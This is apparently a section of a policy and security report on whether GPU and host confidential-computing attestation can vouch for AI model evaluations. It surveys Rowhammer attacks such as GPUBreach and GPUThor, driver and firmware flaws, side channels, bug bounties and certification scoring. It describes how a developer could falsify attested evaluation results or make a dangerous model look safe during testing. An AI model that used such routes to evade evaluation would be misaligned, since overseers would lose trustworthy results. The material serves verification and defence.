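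GPUBreach's attacks on the GPU matter even more for an evaluation. GPUBreach changed a single branch instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic, while it was in GPU memory, and accuracy fell from as much as 80% to zero. The weights were unchanged, so a hash of them taken after the run would have matched one taken before. GPUBreach also copied a language model's weights and stole secret keys from an NVIDIA cryptography library.

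An attacker with this much access could in principle replace the whole model after the host had hashed it. More selective changes may also be possible. Lin and colleagues cite *PrisonBreak*, which describes jailbreaking language models (making them answer requests they would normally refuse) by flipping at most 25 chosen bits. A prover would want the opposite, a dangerous model that appears safe during the test, which GPUBreach didn't attempt to produce.

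### GPUThor: getting past ECC

The same Toronto group then attacked the defence that NVIDIA had recommended. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *GPUThor* that GPUs merge many repeated requests for the same data, so earlier attacks had activated their target rows less often than intended. They also found that the memory's own defence acts only about once every 72 refresh intervals, not at every interval, as earlier researchers had assumed. An attack designed around these two facts could activate the target rows much more often than the decoys.

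The team compared the new method with GPUHammer's on four Ampere workstation cards, with ECC off. They attacked four banks on each card for 24 hours per bank.

| Card | Flips, GPUHammer | Flips, GPUThor | GPUThor flips per gigabyte | Places where two bits flipped within 16 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 114,488 | 53 |
| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 377,552 | 306 |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 75,024 | 15 |
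| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 72,768 | 13 |

The last column matters because of how ECC works. NVIDIA doesn't publish its method, but the team inferred that each 16 bytes of data has one byte of check bits, enough to correct one flipped bit or detect two. Three flips can look the same as one flip somewhere else. The GPU then flips a bit that was correct, leaving four wrong bits, and records a successful correction.

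The team could test ECC only on their own A6000, because the cloud provider that rented them the other three cards didn't let customers turn it on. In four banks they caused 94 errors that the GPU detected but couldn't correct, and one triple flip that it failed to recognise. Both kinds of error led to root access on the host:

- The unrecognised error didn't interrupt the program, so the attackers could use it with the IOMMU on or off.
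- After a detected error, the GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds before the driver stopped it. The attack needed less than one millisecond of this, but it worked only with the IOMMU off. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were in suitable places.

Finding usable errors took about four days, and gaining control of the memory then took less than two minutes. With ECC off, the whole attack took about a minute on each of the four cards.

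The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* wrongly states that the attack gained root access on all four cards with ECC on. The paper demonstrates this only on the A6000. The A5000 may well be easier to attack, because with ECC off it produced far more double flips and two triple flips.

The team reported its findings to NVIDIA on 29 April 2026 and published them on 25 August, when NVIDIA's requested embargo ended. NVIDIA issued a security notice on 21 August. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing resources among researchers, pointed its members to that notice and told them to check that both ECC and the IOMMU were on. It also warned that a driver update alone doesn't fully fix the problem.

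These settings make the attack much harder. With both on, only one of the 95 errors found on the A6000 would still have given the researchers root access. But they searched only four of the card's 384 banks, and a patient prover could search them all. The researchers planned to release their exploit code on 15 November 2026, so a verifier should now assume that a prover has it.

### Why ECC had looked safe

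NVIDIA recommended ECC in July 2025, and researchers had defeated it by April 2026. The A6000's memory was no weaker by then, but ECC had previously been tested only against a weak attack. ECC can repair isolated bit flips, and GPUHammer had found so few that two almost never landed close together.

There were good reasons to expect ECC to fail. Researchers had already defeated it on three generations of ordinary computer memory (DDR3, DDR4 and DDR5). Hu and colleagues described ECC as a stopgap, and the GPUBreach paper warned that three or more bit flips could get past it.

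Even a careful negative result can be misleading. Hu and colleagues tried attack patterns lasting two refresh intervals and concluded that patterns within a single interval were still best. GPUThor used patterns lasting six intervals and found about 150 times as many flips per bank on the same model of card.

If a vendor reports that testing found no bit flips, a verifier should ask how many cards the testers tried, how much memory they covered, how long they spent and which patterns they used. It should also ask whether the testers designed new patterns for that chip or reused ones designed for another. A year ago, a test that reused GPUHammer's patterns would have found only 19 flips in four days on the A4500, making the card look nearly immune.

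### Whether the attacks carry over to HBM

The successful attacks were all on cards with GDDR6 memory, but the leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). According to the GPUBreach paper, there was no known demonstration of a Rowhammer attack on a server GPU with HBM as of spring 2026.

GPUThor tested one such GPU, an A30 with HBM2, and found no bit flips. It also found none on the A10, the L4, the L40, the RTX 4090, a laptop RTX 3080 or several Ada workstation cards. It tested one gigabyte of memory on each. These GPUs may resist Rowhammer, or their built-in defences may resist only the patterns designed for the A6000. The A10 has the same processor design as the A6000, so a GPU's processor isn't a reliable guide to whether its memory is vulnerable.

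Lin and colleagues cite laboratory tests in which cells in HBM2 chips on a special test board flipped after about 20,000 activations, roughly 30% to 60% more than the most vulnerable cells on GPUThor's four cards needed. Researchers can control the memory on a test board directly, but an attacker on a real GPU has to work through its caches and memory controller and get past any defences in the memory itself.

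Newer chips have additional protection. HBM3 has ECC inside the memory chip, and its standard includes Refresh Management, which gives the memory extra time to refresh rows during heavy use. From the A100 onwards, NVIDIA's server GPUs can also confine a detected error to the program that caused it, so the whole GPU doesn't have to stop.

These defenses don't show that the H100 and B200 are safe. Researchers have already defeated ECC inside DDR5 chips. Refresh Management can be in a standard and still go unused. Researchers found that processors with DDR5 memory never activate it, so a verifier should ask NVIDIA whether the H100 and B200 do. A GPU can confine an error only if it detects it, and the GPU attacked in GPUThor didn't detect a triple bit flip. NVIDIA says in its own notice that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs may be affected.

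Rowhammer is a plausible threat to the H100, but no one has publicly demonstrated it on that chip. The successful attack on an A6000 doesn't justify rejecting an H100 evaluation, but one unsuccessful test on an A30 is far too little evidence to rule the attack out.

### GPUs in confidential mode

None of the five attacks has a published result for a GPU in confidential mode. The GPUBreach paper lists the attack's effect in that mode as "unknown" but notes that the memory feature the attack relies on is available there.

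Confidential mode should block some of these attack routes. It normally gives the GPU to one confidential virtual machine (CVM) at a time, so an attacker can't rent a share of the same GPU. The GPU also can't read or write the CVM's private memory, which should prevent GDDRHammer and GeForge from spreading to the host the way they did.

The firewall around the GPU's protected memory doesn't remove the physical weakness that Rowhammer exploits. It blocks forbidden requests, but a Rowhammer program makes only permitted requests to its own rows. If a program inside the confidential virtual machine (CVM) could hammer the GPU's memory, the firewall would not block it.

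The developer may be able to put such a program there during an evaluation. Developers often write their own GPU code to make a model run faster, and an auditor might accept that code as part of the model. The sandbox in *Attestable Audits* might not confine code that can corrupt the GPU's page tables. If GPUBreach's driver flaw can also be exploited in confidential mode, the code might take over the CVM and falsify the hashes in the report. Encrypting messages between the driver and the GPU may prevent this, but some of the surrounding data is unencrypted, so somebody needs to test whether it does.

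The simplest precaution is to let only code that the auditor has read run on the GPU. The auditor could also record the GPU's error counts before and after the evaluation, since hammering usually causes many corrected errors. But GPUThor found that the count becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and that a triple flip is counted as an ordinary corrected error. The verifier should also check whether the signed report shows that ECC was on, because a prover who owns the machine can turn it off.

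### Flaws in drivers, firmware and other software

An attacker who finds a suitable software flaw doesn't need to flip any bits. NVIDIA regularly announces such flaws, and government agencies pass the announcements on. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-830)* (2026) lists vulnerabilities in Triton Inference Server, which runs models and answers requests, and in two operating systems for network switches. A week later, the Centre's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) added network-management software and the DGX Spark, a small desktop AI computer.

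The two notices list products and versions but don't describe what an attacker could do. For an evaluation, what an attacker could do depends mainly on where the software runs.

| Where the flaw is | What a serious flaw could do to an evaluation |
|---|---|
| GPU driver, inside the CVM | Let an attacker control the CVM and write false hashes or scores into a genuine report |
| GPU firmware | Expose or alter the weights, or make the GPU sign false measurements |
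| Container tools, which give packaged applications access to the GPU | Let a developer's package escape from its sandbox into the rest of the CVM |
| Model-serving software such as Triton | Let a specially written request change later answers or read the test questions |
| Network and management software outside the CVM | Mainly delay or stop a run, provided that the data is encrypted |

In the first four cases, the report could still pass every check because the flaw would be in the approved software. A verifier can reject GPU driver and firmware versions with known problems, but it can do the same for container tools and serving software only if the CVM's measurements cover them.

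Mistakes in the evaluation's own GPU code are harder to catch. The GPUThor paper cites earlier research in which memory errors in CUDA programs let attackers take control of those programs and tamper with a model. A developer could leave such an error in its code on purpose and trigger it with a particular input during the test. An auditor who found the error would have trouble proving it was deliberate.

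### Side channels on the GPU

An attacker can also use one program to gather information about another that shares its GPU, without changing anything. In attacks cited by the GPUThor and GPUBreach papers, researchers recovered parts of language-model answers left in GPU memory, inferred details of a model from how it used the GPU, and collected information over the links between GPUs.

These attacks threaten an evaluation indirectly. The developer already has the weights, so the main secret at risk is the auditor's set of test questions. The auditor can limit the damage from a leak by using each set only once.

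Giving the whole GPU to one confidential virtual machine (CVM) should stop attacks that need a second program on the same chip. It may not stop attacks across the links between GPUs, because the attacker could be using a neighbouring GPU. An auditor could therefore ask that every GPU in the server, including idle ones, be reserved for the evaluation.

The table below summarises the attacks. The last column assumes that the GPU is in confidential mode. No one has published a test of any of the Rowhammer attacks in that mode.

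| Attack | Hardware | Access needed | Relevance to an attested evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000, ECC off | Run code on the GPU | Could damage the weights after the host has hashed them |
| GDDRHammer | 16 of 17 RTX A6000s, ECC off | Run code on the GPU; IOMMU off to reach the host | Could change anything in GPU memory; confidential mode should block its route to the host |
| GeForge | RTX 3060 | Run code on the GPU; IOMMU off to reach the host | Same as GDDRHammer |
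| GPUBreach | RTX A6000, ECC off | Run code on the GPU; works with the IOMMU on | Could alter the model's program as well as its weights; the driver flaw might threaten the CVM |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000; ECC defeated on the A6000 | Run code on the GPU; one version works with the IOMMU on | ECC alone is not an adequate defence; effect on HBM chips unknown |
| Laboratory Rowhammer tests | HBM2 chips on a test board | Direct control of the memory | HBM cells can flip, but this is not an attack on a working GPU |
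| Software flaws | Any system running an affected version | Depends on the flaw; often the ability to supply code or input | Could falsify a result while the report passes its checks |
| GPU side channels | Various GPUs | Usually, run code on the same GPU or a connected one | Could reveal the auditor's questions, but does not change the score directly |

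## Measuring how much testing has been done

Nobody has published a Rowhammer attack that works on an H100 in confidential mode. The chip may resist such attacks, or too few capable people may have tried them. To judge which is more likely, a verifier needs to know who has attacked the chip, what they could see, and how hard they tried.

### The case that AI chips are under-tested

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a survey of unsolved technical questions in AI policy, reported that nobody knew how secure the TEEs on AI accelerators were because independent testing was lacking. The survey notes that similar testing of TEEs on ordinary processors had uncovered many potential vulnerabilities. It calls for research on the GPU System Processor in particular.

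In discussing evaluations, Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that AI chips have not had enough real-world testing to justify confidence in their security. They are also unsure how hard it would be to cheat on existing hardware. They think trustworthy evaluations could take several years to achieve if the chips turn out to have unfixable flaws.

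Most of the evidence about how companies behave comes from Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts. The hardware security academics in two interviews said that chip companies rarely engage leading research laboratories to attack their products. Another expert said it was "very difficult" to persuade companies to give up performance for security.

In six interviews, experts recommended building a separate, security-only module into the chip, because a simpler part is easier to protect. One of the six also said that researchers had broken the guarantees of every such module they had obtained. Baker and colleagues add that NVIDIA's GPUs lack such a module and rely on the GPU System Processor, which has many other jobs. This is only partly right for the H100, because Gu and colleagues describe its SEC2 processor, which probably signs the attestation reports, as designed specifically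 for confidential computing. But ordinary user-level software can also send work to SEC2, so it is less isolated than the experts would like.

Two interviews are weak evidence about a whole industry, and academics may not hear about testing that companies commission privately. None of these sources claims that an AI chip's attestation has been broken. Baker and colleagues concede that existing features may prove secure enough, but they and the others argue that a verifier has no good grounds for assuming that they are.

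The argument now applies mainly to the accelerator. Researchers have tested Intel's and AMD's host-processor TEEs for years and have forged reports from both, so the host's problem is no longer a lack of testing.

### Five questions to ask about a test

"Independently tested" can describe a week of testing on a rented server or a year of testing with access to the source code, so the scale below separates the factors that matter.

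| Question | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tested? | The vendor | Outsiders working with the vendor | Outsiders working independently |
| What could they see? | Public material, without the main firmware's source code | Source code of the main firmware | All relevant source code and the circuit design |
| How long did they have? | Weeks, or not stated | Months | Years |
| What did they attack? | Code or a simulation | Working hardware, through software | Working hardware, including physical attacks |
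| What could they gain? | Nothing | Pay, a publication, or a safer product for their own use | A reward close to what a cheat would pay for the flaw |

A verifier shouldn't add the scores up, because even years of attacking a chip through software don't test whether someone can open the package and read the key. The zeros matter most because they mark the attacks that the testers were very unlikely to find.

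A security review that is independent of the chip's vendor may still not be enough for a treaty. A Chinese verifier might reject an American company's review of an American chip, even if the review was done well.

### Reviews of the host processors

Google runs a large cloud business on Intel and AMD processors, so it has its own reasons to look for flaws in them. Forshaw (2022) describes Google's review of the security processor in AMD's EPYC Milan chips. AMD provided the firmware's source code and production samples on which the team could try hardware attacks. The work took several months, according to Google Cloud's *Security through collaboration*, and AMD's firmware team took part. The reviewers found 19 issues, ranging from misused cryptography to memory corruption, and AMD fixed them.

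Researchers have also taken over the security processor on Milan chips and extracted the root seed for its attestation keys, so a verifier has to read even a good review alongside the published attacks on the same chip.

Intel's TDX has had more reviews than any comparable technology. Before release, Intel invited selected hackers to attack a simulated version in two paid rounds over several months. Google then spent nine months reviewing the unreleased source code. Its team considered 81 possible lines of attack, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Audit Finds Vulnerabilities in Intel TDX*. Google Project Zero (2023) reports ten confirmed vulnerabilities, all fixed before the final products shipped.

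Version 1.5 of TDX then added 34,862 lines of code, much of it to let a running virtual machine move between servers. Microsoft reviewed this version with Intel over four months, working together on site for the last two weeks. *Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel* (Hania, Villard and colleagues, 2024) reports 29 lines of attack and six vulnerabilities, three of which broke TDX's central security guarantees.

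One of those three allowed forged attestation. When a virtual machine was moved, only a key held by a helper machine protected the record of what the virtual machine had loaded, and an attacker could supply the helper. The attacker could then change the record, and TDX would put a valid signature on a report containing false measurements. Intel fixed the flaw, which had a public severity score of only 6.0 out of 10 ("medium").

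Google reviewed TDX again in 2025, this time version 1.5. The review lasted five months, according to Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports five more vulnerabilities, one of which let a malicious hypervisor take over a protected virtual machine completely. Intel says it has fixed all five. Unlike Google's first team, this team had a working TDX server. Microsoft's team had relied mainly on an emulator it wrote for the purpose.

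The two reviews of version 1.5 give a rough idea of how much a good team misses. If the five vulnerabilities Google found were already in the code that Microsoft's team read, Microsoft's team caught at most 6 of 11, or 55%, because both teams may have missed others. Its share would be higher if some of the five were introduced in later updates or were outside its scope.

Both reviews also left out parts that a verifier depends on:

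- Neither covered MCHECK, the closed Intel firmware that checks the machine's configuration before TDX starts. Swidowski and colleagues could not obtain its source code.
- Neither covered the SGX program that signs TDX's reports. TEE.fail later stole a key from the same signing chain.
- Swidowski and colleagues excluded attacks that reveal a virtual machine's patterns of memory access, the class to which TDXRay belongs.

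### Reviews of the GPU

The public reviews of GPU-CC look weaker on this scale, mainly because the testers could see so little of the system. Gu and colleagues had working H100s and the source code of some drivers, but not the GPU's firmware. They say this closed design makes it hard to judge whether GPU-CC meets its security requirements or would withstand various attacks. They also cite six recent papers on making GPU-CC faster. Researchers can study speed with an ordinary installation, but they have to reconstruct the firmware before they can study it.

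CENSUS, an Athens security firm, tested the H100 together with an Intel TDX host on early-access machines in Google's cloud. It reports in *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) that the main attestation steps worked as expected and several launch measurements were reproducible, but that it couldn't independently verify the firmware at the root of the chain. It also warns that the signing process concentrates trust in the vendors. CENSUS mainly checked whether attestation works when no one is trying to cheat, so its results are weak evidence about whether an attacker could forge an attestation.

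| Review | Who | Access | Time | Target | Gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forshaw: AMD security processor | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 19 issues |
| Google Project Zero: TDX 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 vulnerabilities |
| Hania and colleagues: TDX 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 vulnerabilities |
| Swidowski and colleagues: TDX 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 vulnerabilities |
| Gu and colleagues: H100 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Exposed metadata and timing; no forged report |
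| CENSUS: H100 with TDX | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Firmware not verifiable; no forged report |

The scores are judgements, and the zeros for time mean only that the publications don't state how long the work took. The pattern in the "Access" column is clearer. All four teams that could read the main firmware's source code found at least five vulnerabilities. Neither team that studied the H100 could read the GPU's firmware, and neither forged a report. This is weak evidence that the H100 is more secure, because the teams that studied it had less access.

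NVIDIA may have commissioned outside audits or certifications of its security processors. A verifier should ask whether it has and request the full reports, because a private audit helps NVIDIA much more than anyone else. A certificate alone would not be enough evidence of security. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who, in 2020, used a laptop to break an Intel security module that had a high security certification.

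### What a flaw is worth

Companies can also pay outsiders to find flaws, through what is called a bug bounty. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues quoted NVIDIA as having no such programme, in wording that appears on an NVIDIA policy page from February 2022. Soon afterwards, *Intigriti teams with NVIDIA to launch bug bounty and vulnerability disclosure program* (Barlow, 2025) announced two private bounties and an unpaid reporting scheme for all NVIDIA products.

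NVIDIA now also runs a public bounty program, which offers up to $15,000 for a flaw in the CUDA Toolkit or the Container Toolkit and was still receiving reports in November 2026. The published list of targets does not include the GPU's firmware, its security processors or the attestation service. The CUDA driver's interfaces are on the list, but a flaw in them earns at most $5,000.

The rules fit a cloud customer's concerns better than a verifier's. They exclude attacks that need physical access and, for the Container Toolkit, attacks that start with control of the container runtime or its configuration. A prover has that control on its own servers. Participants need written permission to discuss what they find, so even an active programme may add little to the public record.

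Someone who finds a way to forge H100 reports can still tell NVIDIA through the reporting scheme, which NVIDIA says pays no bounties. The private programmes may pay for such a flaw. One covers "core AI elements", but Barlow does not say what those elements are.

Google offered Lin and colleagues a $600 bounty for reporting GPUBreach, an attack that could take over a whole machine from an ordinary GPU program. Serious flaws in Google's Chrome browser sometimes earn $43,000, about 70 times as much. Google may have judged that the attack posed little danger to its own cloud, since the team had demonstrated it on a workstation card. That would be a sensible basis for Google's bounty, but a treaty verifier would still care about such an attack, and nobody sets bounties on the verifier's behalf.

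Even generous bug bounty programmes pay little compared with what a state can spend. Baker and colleagues found that companies rarely offer more than $100,000 for the most serious hardware flaws. On RAND's scale, a standard operation by a leading cyber institution has a budget of up to $10 million. An expert who found a way to forge attestation reports would therefore disclose it to the vendor, rather than sell it, only out of honesty or a wish to publish.

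### When the owner is the attacker

Most owners of data-centre GPUs have no reason to attack them. Owners test a product's security harder when it restricts what they can do, and NVIDIA has made at least two such products.

In February 2021 NVIDIA launched the RTX 3060, a gaming card with a limiter that roughly halved its speed at mining Ethereum, then a profitable cryptocurrency. NVIDIA said a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and its firmware would stop anyone from removing the limiter. The next month, NVIDIA accidentally released a driver that disabled the limiter in some set-ups. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced software that restored full speed on most cards with the limiter. The limiter was far simpler than GPU-CC and had a different purpose, so its failure is weak evidence about the H100's cryptography. The accidental release is more relevant, because GPU-CC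 also depends on NVIDIA never signing the wrong software.

The other product was the Tegra X1, the NVIDIA processor in Nintendo's Switch games console. In April 2018, about a year after the console's launch, hobbyists published a flaw in the chip's start-up code. The flaw let anyone with physical access to a Switch run unapproved software through its USB port. The code was read-only, so neither company could repair consoles already sold. NVIDIA had been selling the same chip in its own television box since 2015, apparently without anyone publishing the flaw. People had a much stronger reason to look for flaws in the Switch, because it was popular and ran only approved games.

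A security flaw can go unpublished for years, as happened with Intel's SGX. SGX reached the market in 2015, and in 2018 the Foreshadow attack extracted its attestation keys using software alone. A verifier who relied on SGX in 2017 could truthfully have said that nobody had published such an attack.

The iPhone is an encouraging example of security improving under sustained attack. In the early and mid-2010s, people who wanted to install unapproved software regularly broke its secure boot, a practice known as jailbreaking. Determined attackers kept looking for flaws for a decade, and Apple kept fixing the ones they found. Baker and colleagues cite a 2024 assessment that public jailbreaking methods by then worked only on phones whose owners had not updated them for several years.

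But attackers could still break into iPhones when no public jailbreak existed. In 2023 the security company Kaspersky discovered that attackers had been compromising its employees' iPhones, in a campaign it traced back to 2019. In one step of the attack, they bypassed a memory protection by writing to hardware registers that Apple had never documented. The H100 also has unexplained registers, and Gu and colleagues found that these could still be read in confidential mode. These registers may well be harmless, but so far only NVIDIA can check.

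These examples are biased because people remember the products that failed, so they can't be used to estimate the share of secure chips that are eventually broken. But they show that serious flaws can go unpublished for years in products that anyone can buy, and that finding them may depend on who has a reason to look.

### What silence is worth

A clean test should lower the verifier's estimate that a chip has a usable flaw, but by how much depends on how likely the test was to find one. Suppose the verifier starts with a probability *p* that a usable flaw exists, and the test would catch such a flaw with probability *d*. If the test finds nothing, the probability becomes

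*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

If 50 of 100 chip designs have a usable flaw, a weak test that catches 20% of flaws identifies 10 of the flawed designs. Of the 90 that pass, 40 are flawed, so a passing design still has a 44% chance of being flawed. A thorough test that catches 90% of flaws passes only 5 flawed designs along with the 50 good ones, which reduces that chance to 9%.

| Chance of a usable flaw before testing | After a clean test that catches 20% | That catches 55% | That catches 90% |
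|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44% | 31% | 9% |
| 80% | 76% | 64% | 29% |

The 55% column uses the generous estimate for Microsoft's team, which had the source code and four months. For a clean result to lower a 50% prior to 5%, the tolerance suggested earlier for a treaty, the test would need to catch about 95% of usable flaws. With an 80% prior, it would need to catch almost 99%.

Fifty percent may be a generous starting point for GPU-CC. It was the first commercial technology of its type, it is complex, and every public source-level review of the comparable host technologies found vulnerabilities. But many vulnerabilities don't let anyone forge a report, and NVIDIA could learn from Intel's and AMD's mistakes. A verifier could reasonably choose a lower number, but should choose it before looking at the test results.

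Several weak tests can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Ten independent tests that each catch 20% of flaws would together catch about 89%. But hardware tests often aren't independent. Ten teams that all lack the firmware's source code, for example, will tend to miss the same firmware flaws. Running only software on an H100 gives a team no information about the cost of opening its package, so for that attack *d* is zero and the prior doesn't change.

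The calculation also assumes that whoever finds a flaw announces it. If a test would catch 90% of flaws but the finders would publish only half of what they found, the absence of a published flaw is only as informative as a clean result from a test that catches 45%. A 50% prior then falls only to 35%. Finders have many reasons to keep quiet. For example, vendors ask for embargoes, which lasted about eight months for AMD's Fabricked flaw, and intelligence agencies may want to use what they find. A verifier who sees no published attack on the H100 can't tell whether no one has found one or someone has found one and not disclosed it.

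### What the vendors can say in reply

Vendors test their own products, and their staff have better access than any outsider. Kodalapura describes an Intel research team that listed platform-level threats to TDX and looks for flaws through code review and attack exercises. Intel (2026) also reports using formal verification, which proves mathematically that part of a circuit obeys a stated rule for every possible input. This can expose errors that ordinary tests would never trigger. Intel acknowledges that the method becomes very resource-intensive for large designs and can miss bugs if the rules are badly written.

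NVIDIA presumably does similar work, but a verifier can't rely on it much because NVIDIA says it doesn't share internal security test findings with outsiders, a practice it describes as normal for the industry. Internal teams also tend to test against the company's own threat model. If that model excludes attacks by a chip's owner who has a laboratory, the testers have little reason to spend months on them. In a treaty, the government whose claims the vendor would be vouching for may also have influence over the vendor.

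Another reply, which has some merit, is that published flaws show outside scrutiny is working. NVIDIA publicly thanks outside researchers for flaws reported in 2026, including four credited to Alex Matrosov. A product with a long list of repaired flaws may be safer than one that nobody has examined.

Flaw counts can support conflicting conclusions. Intel says outsiders have found only one vulnerability in its processors released since 2023, against ten in AMD's, and treats this as proof of better engineering. But the difference could also mean that outsiders have examined AMD's processors more closely. Intel has said its own staff found all 21 of its hardware vulnerabilities in 2024. Baker and colleagues treat this as a sign of too little outside testing, though it could equally be a sign of good internal testing. The counts also depend on what a company agrees to count, and Intel did not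 plan to count interposer attacks.

Having equally capable teams repeat the same effort would be more informative. If each team finds fewer serious flaws than the last in unchanged code, the product is probably improving. TDX doesn't yet pass this test, because its code grew between reviews and the latest review still found a way to take it over completely. GPU-CC can't be judged this way until somebody publishes a first source-level review.

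The number of chips in use, which vendors might also point to, is a poor measure of security testing. NVIDIA shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023, according to an estimate that Baker and colleagues cite. Everyday use is a good test of reliability, since customers would surely have noticed if the chips didn't work, but it tests security only if some of the users are attacking. Most customers use confidential mode, if at all, to protect their own data, and someone who did forge reports for profit would have a strong reason to hide it.

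Wide deployment also raises the cost of finding a flaw late. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. If inspectors discovered an unrepairable flaw after a treaty came into force, governments might prefer to keep accepting the reports rather than pay to replace the chips.

### AI on both sides

AI makes it easier for both attackers and defenders to search for flaws. Swidowski and colleagues used Gemini, Google's AI model, to analyse TDX's code, and NotebookLM, another Google AI tool, to navigate its long specifications. They used these tools because language models had improved greatly since Google's first review. Two conventional code-analysis tools produced few findings.

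If a verifier has access to the design, an AI-assisted team can read more of the firmware in the same few months, so a clean result should count for more. The chip's circuits are harder to assess. The survey *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) includes a trial on NVDLA, an accelerator whose design is public. The trial was deliberately limited to one module, which receives configuration requests, and tested whether that module could stop unauthorised requests before they reached the rest of the chip. The survey lists reliable reference answers and benchmarks for accelerators among the things the field still lacks. Without them, a verifier can't estimate *d* for an AI tool, however many bugs the tool reports.

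NVDLA was available for the trial because anyone can download it. The H100's design is secret, so an outside verifier can use an AI tool only on its open drivers, public documents and visible behaviour. NVIDIA can analyse the full design, as could a state that had stolen it or compelled someone to hand it over. Secrecy used to slow attackers partly because skilled people need a long time to understand an unfamiliar chip, and AI shortens that work for anyone who has the design files. NVIDIA could reduce the imbalance by giving approved testers those files.

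Test results also lose value as attack tools improve. A team that found nothing in 2024 showed that any flaws were hard to find with the people and tools available then, but a prover can attack the same chip with the tools of 2026. Software vendors can respond to faster discovery with faster patches, but a flaw in an H100's permanent start-up code would stay there for the life of the chip, and a stolen key would remain useful until NVIDIA revoked its certificate. A verifier should therefore date every test and repeat the search when much better tools appear, even if the chip hasn't changed.

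Faster discovery may not make the public record more complete. OpenAI and Anthropic have restricted access to the cryptographic weaknesses their models found, with good reason, since publishing them would help attackers. If laboratories treat hardware flaws the same way, a verifier could find no published attacks on a chip that several organisations already know how to break. The verifier would need an agreement with those organisations to learn about flaws in the hardware it relies on before the public does.

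## Designing the tests that are missing

A test programme for AI chips can build on the testing of smartcards and payment terminals, which laboratories have spent decades attacking before governments and banks rely on them. Much of that work follows the Common Criteria, an international standard under which a licensed laboratory evaluates a product and a certification body approves the result. The United States also has FIPS 140-3, a standard for products that perform cryptography.

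### What existing certificates cover

The most relevant part of the Common Criteria is vulnerability analysis, in which the laboratory looks for weaknesses and tries to exploit them. It has five levels. At AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2, a product has to resist an attacker with "basic" potential. AVA_VAN.3, AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5 raise that to "enhanced-basic", "moderate" and "high" potential respectively.

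Vendors usually advertise a different number, the Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL), which also covers things like documentation. "EAL4+" means EAL4 plus one or more stricter requirements, so a buyer has to check which ones were added.

According to the chip scoring rules published by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, testing a new chip from scratch at AVA_VAN.5 should take about three person-months (*Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices*, 2025). An OC4 operation on RAND's scale can use 400 times as much labour.

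A Common Criteria certificate also covers only the threats in the product's security target, a document the vendor normally writes. Intel (2025) and AMD treat memory interposers as out of scope, so a security target that followed their policies would leave out the cheapest known way to forge an Intel report. A verifier therefore has to write its own security target.

FIPS 140-3 has four levels, each requiring more evidence and engineering than the one below (Corsec, *FIPS 140-3*). Level 2 requires that tampering leave visible signs, and level 4 requires protection against deliberately induced faults. ISO (2024) defines side-channel test metrics for levels 3 and 4, but the US validation programme may replace ISO's requirements with its own (Schaffer, 2020, *CMVP Approved Non-Invasive Attack Mitigation Test Metrics*). A verifier should therefore ask which side-channel tests the laboratory ran.

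### Scoring an attack

Under ENISA's method, the laboratory scores each successful attack for difficulty, based on time, expertise, knowledge of the design, the number of samples, equipment, and any special test samples. It awards points once for developing the attack and again for repeating it on another device with written instructions. If the easiest attack scores 31 or more, the product counts as resistant to attackers with high potential.

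TEE.fail, the interposer attack that extracted an Intel attestation key, is a useful example. The scores below are unofficial judgements, and they assume that developing the attack took more than a month and required fewer than ten machines.

| Factor | Developing | Repeating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 | 0 | Over a month to develop; under an hour to repeat |
| Expertise | 5 | 2 | Inventing an attack takes an expert; following instructions takes a proficient person |
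| Knowledge of the design | 0 | 0 | The team worked out the memory layout by reverse engineering |
| Access to samples | 0 | 0 | Fewer than ten machines |
| Equipment | 1 | 2 | Under $1,000, well below the €10,000 limit for "standard" equipment |
| Special test samples | 0 | n/a | The attack worked on ordinary processors |
| **Total** | **11** | **4** | **15** |

The time for repeating the attack comes from a news account quoted by Schneier, which describes a three-minute attack that also requires control of the operating system's kernel. The equipment score is based on the tools Chuang and colleagues used: tweezers, simple soldering irons and an outdated, second-hand logic analyser.

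Fifteen points is less than half the threshold, and one point below the score for resisting even a basic attacker. A more generous scorer could decide that the attack needed experts in several fields, that the logic analyser was specialised equipment, and that an expert needs up to a day to repeat the attack. That would raise the total to 26, still five points below the threshold. Even at the earlier estimate of $170,000, the equipment would count only as "specialised", because the top price band starts at €200,000.

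The score could also fall to 11. ENISA normally gives no points for repeating an attack if developing it reveals a master key shared by all the devices. Intel's key belongs to one processor, but it can sign reports for any computer, so it has much the same effect as a master key if the verifier accepts any genuine Intel key.

ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) has a different table for larger devices, with a threshold of 35. TEE.fail scores about 23 on it. The table adds points to an attack if the attacker risks detection while handling the device, but an attack by a prover on its own server gets none of these points.

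These thresholds are still in use. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body, lists them for chips. It notes that the general Common Criteria method uses different values and doesn't separate developing an attack from repeating it. Scores from different tables therefore aren't comparable.

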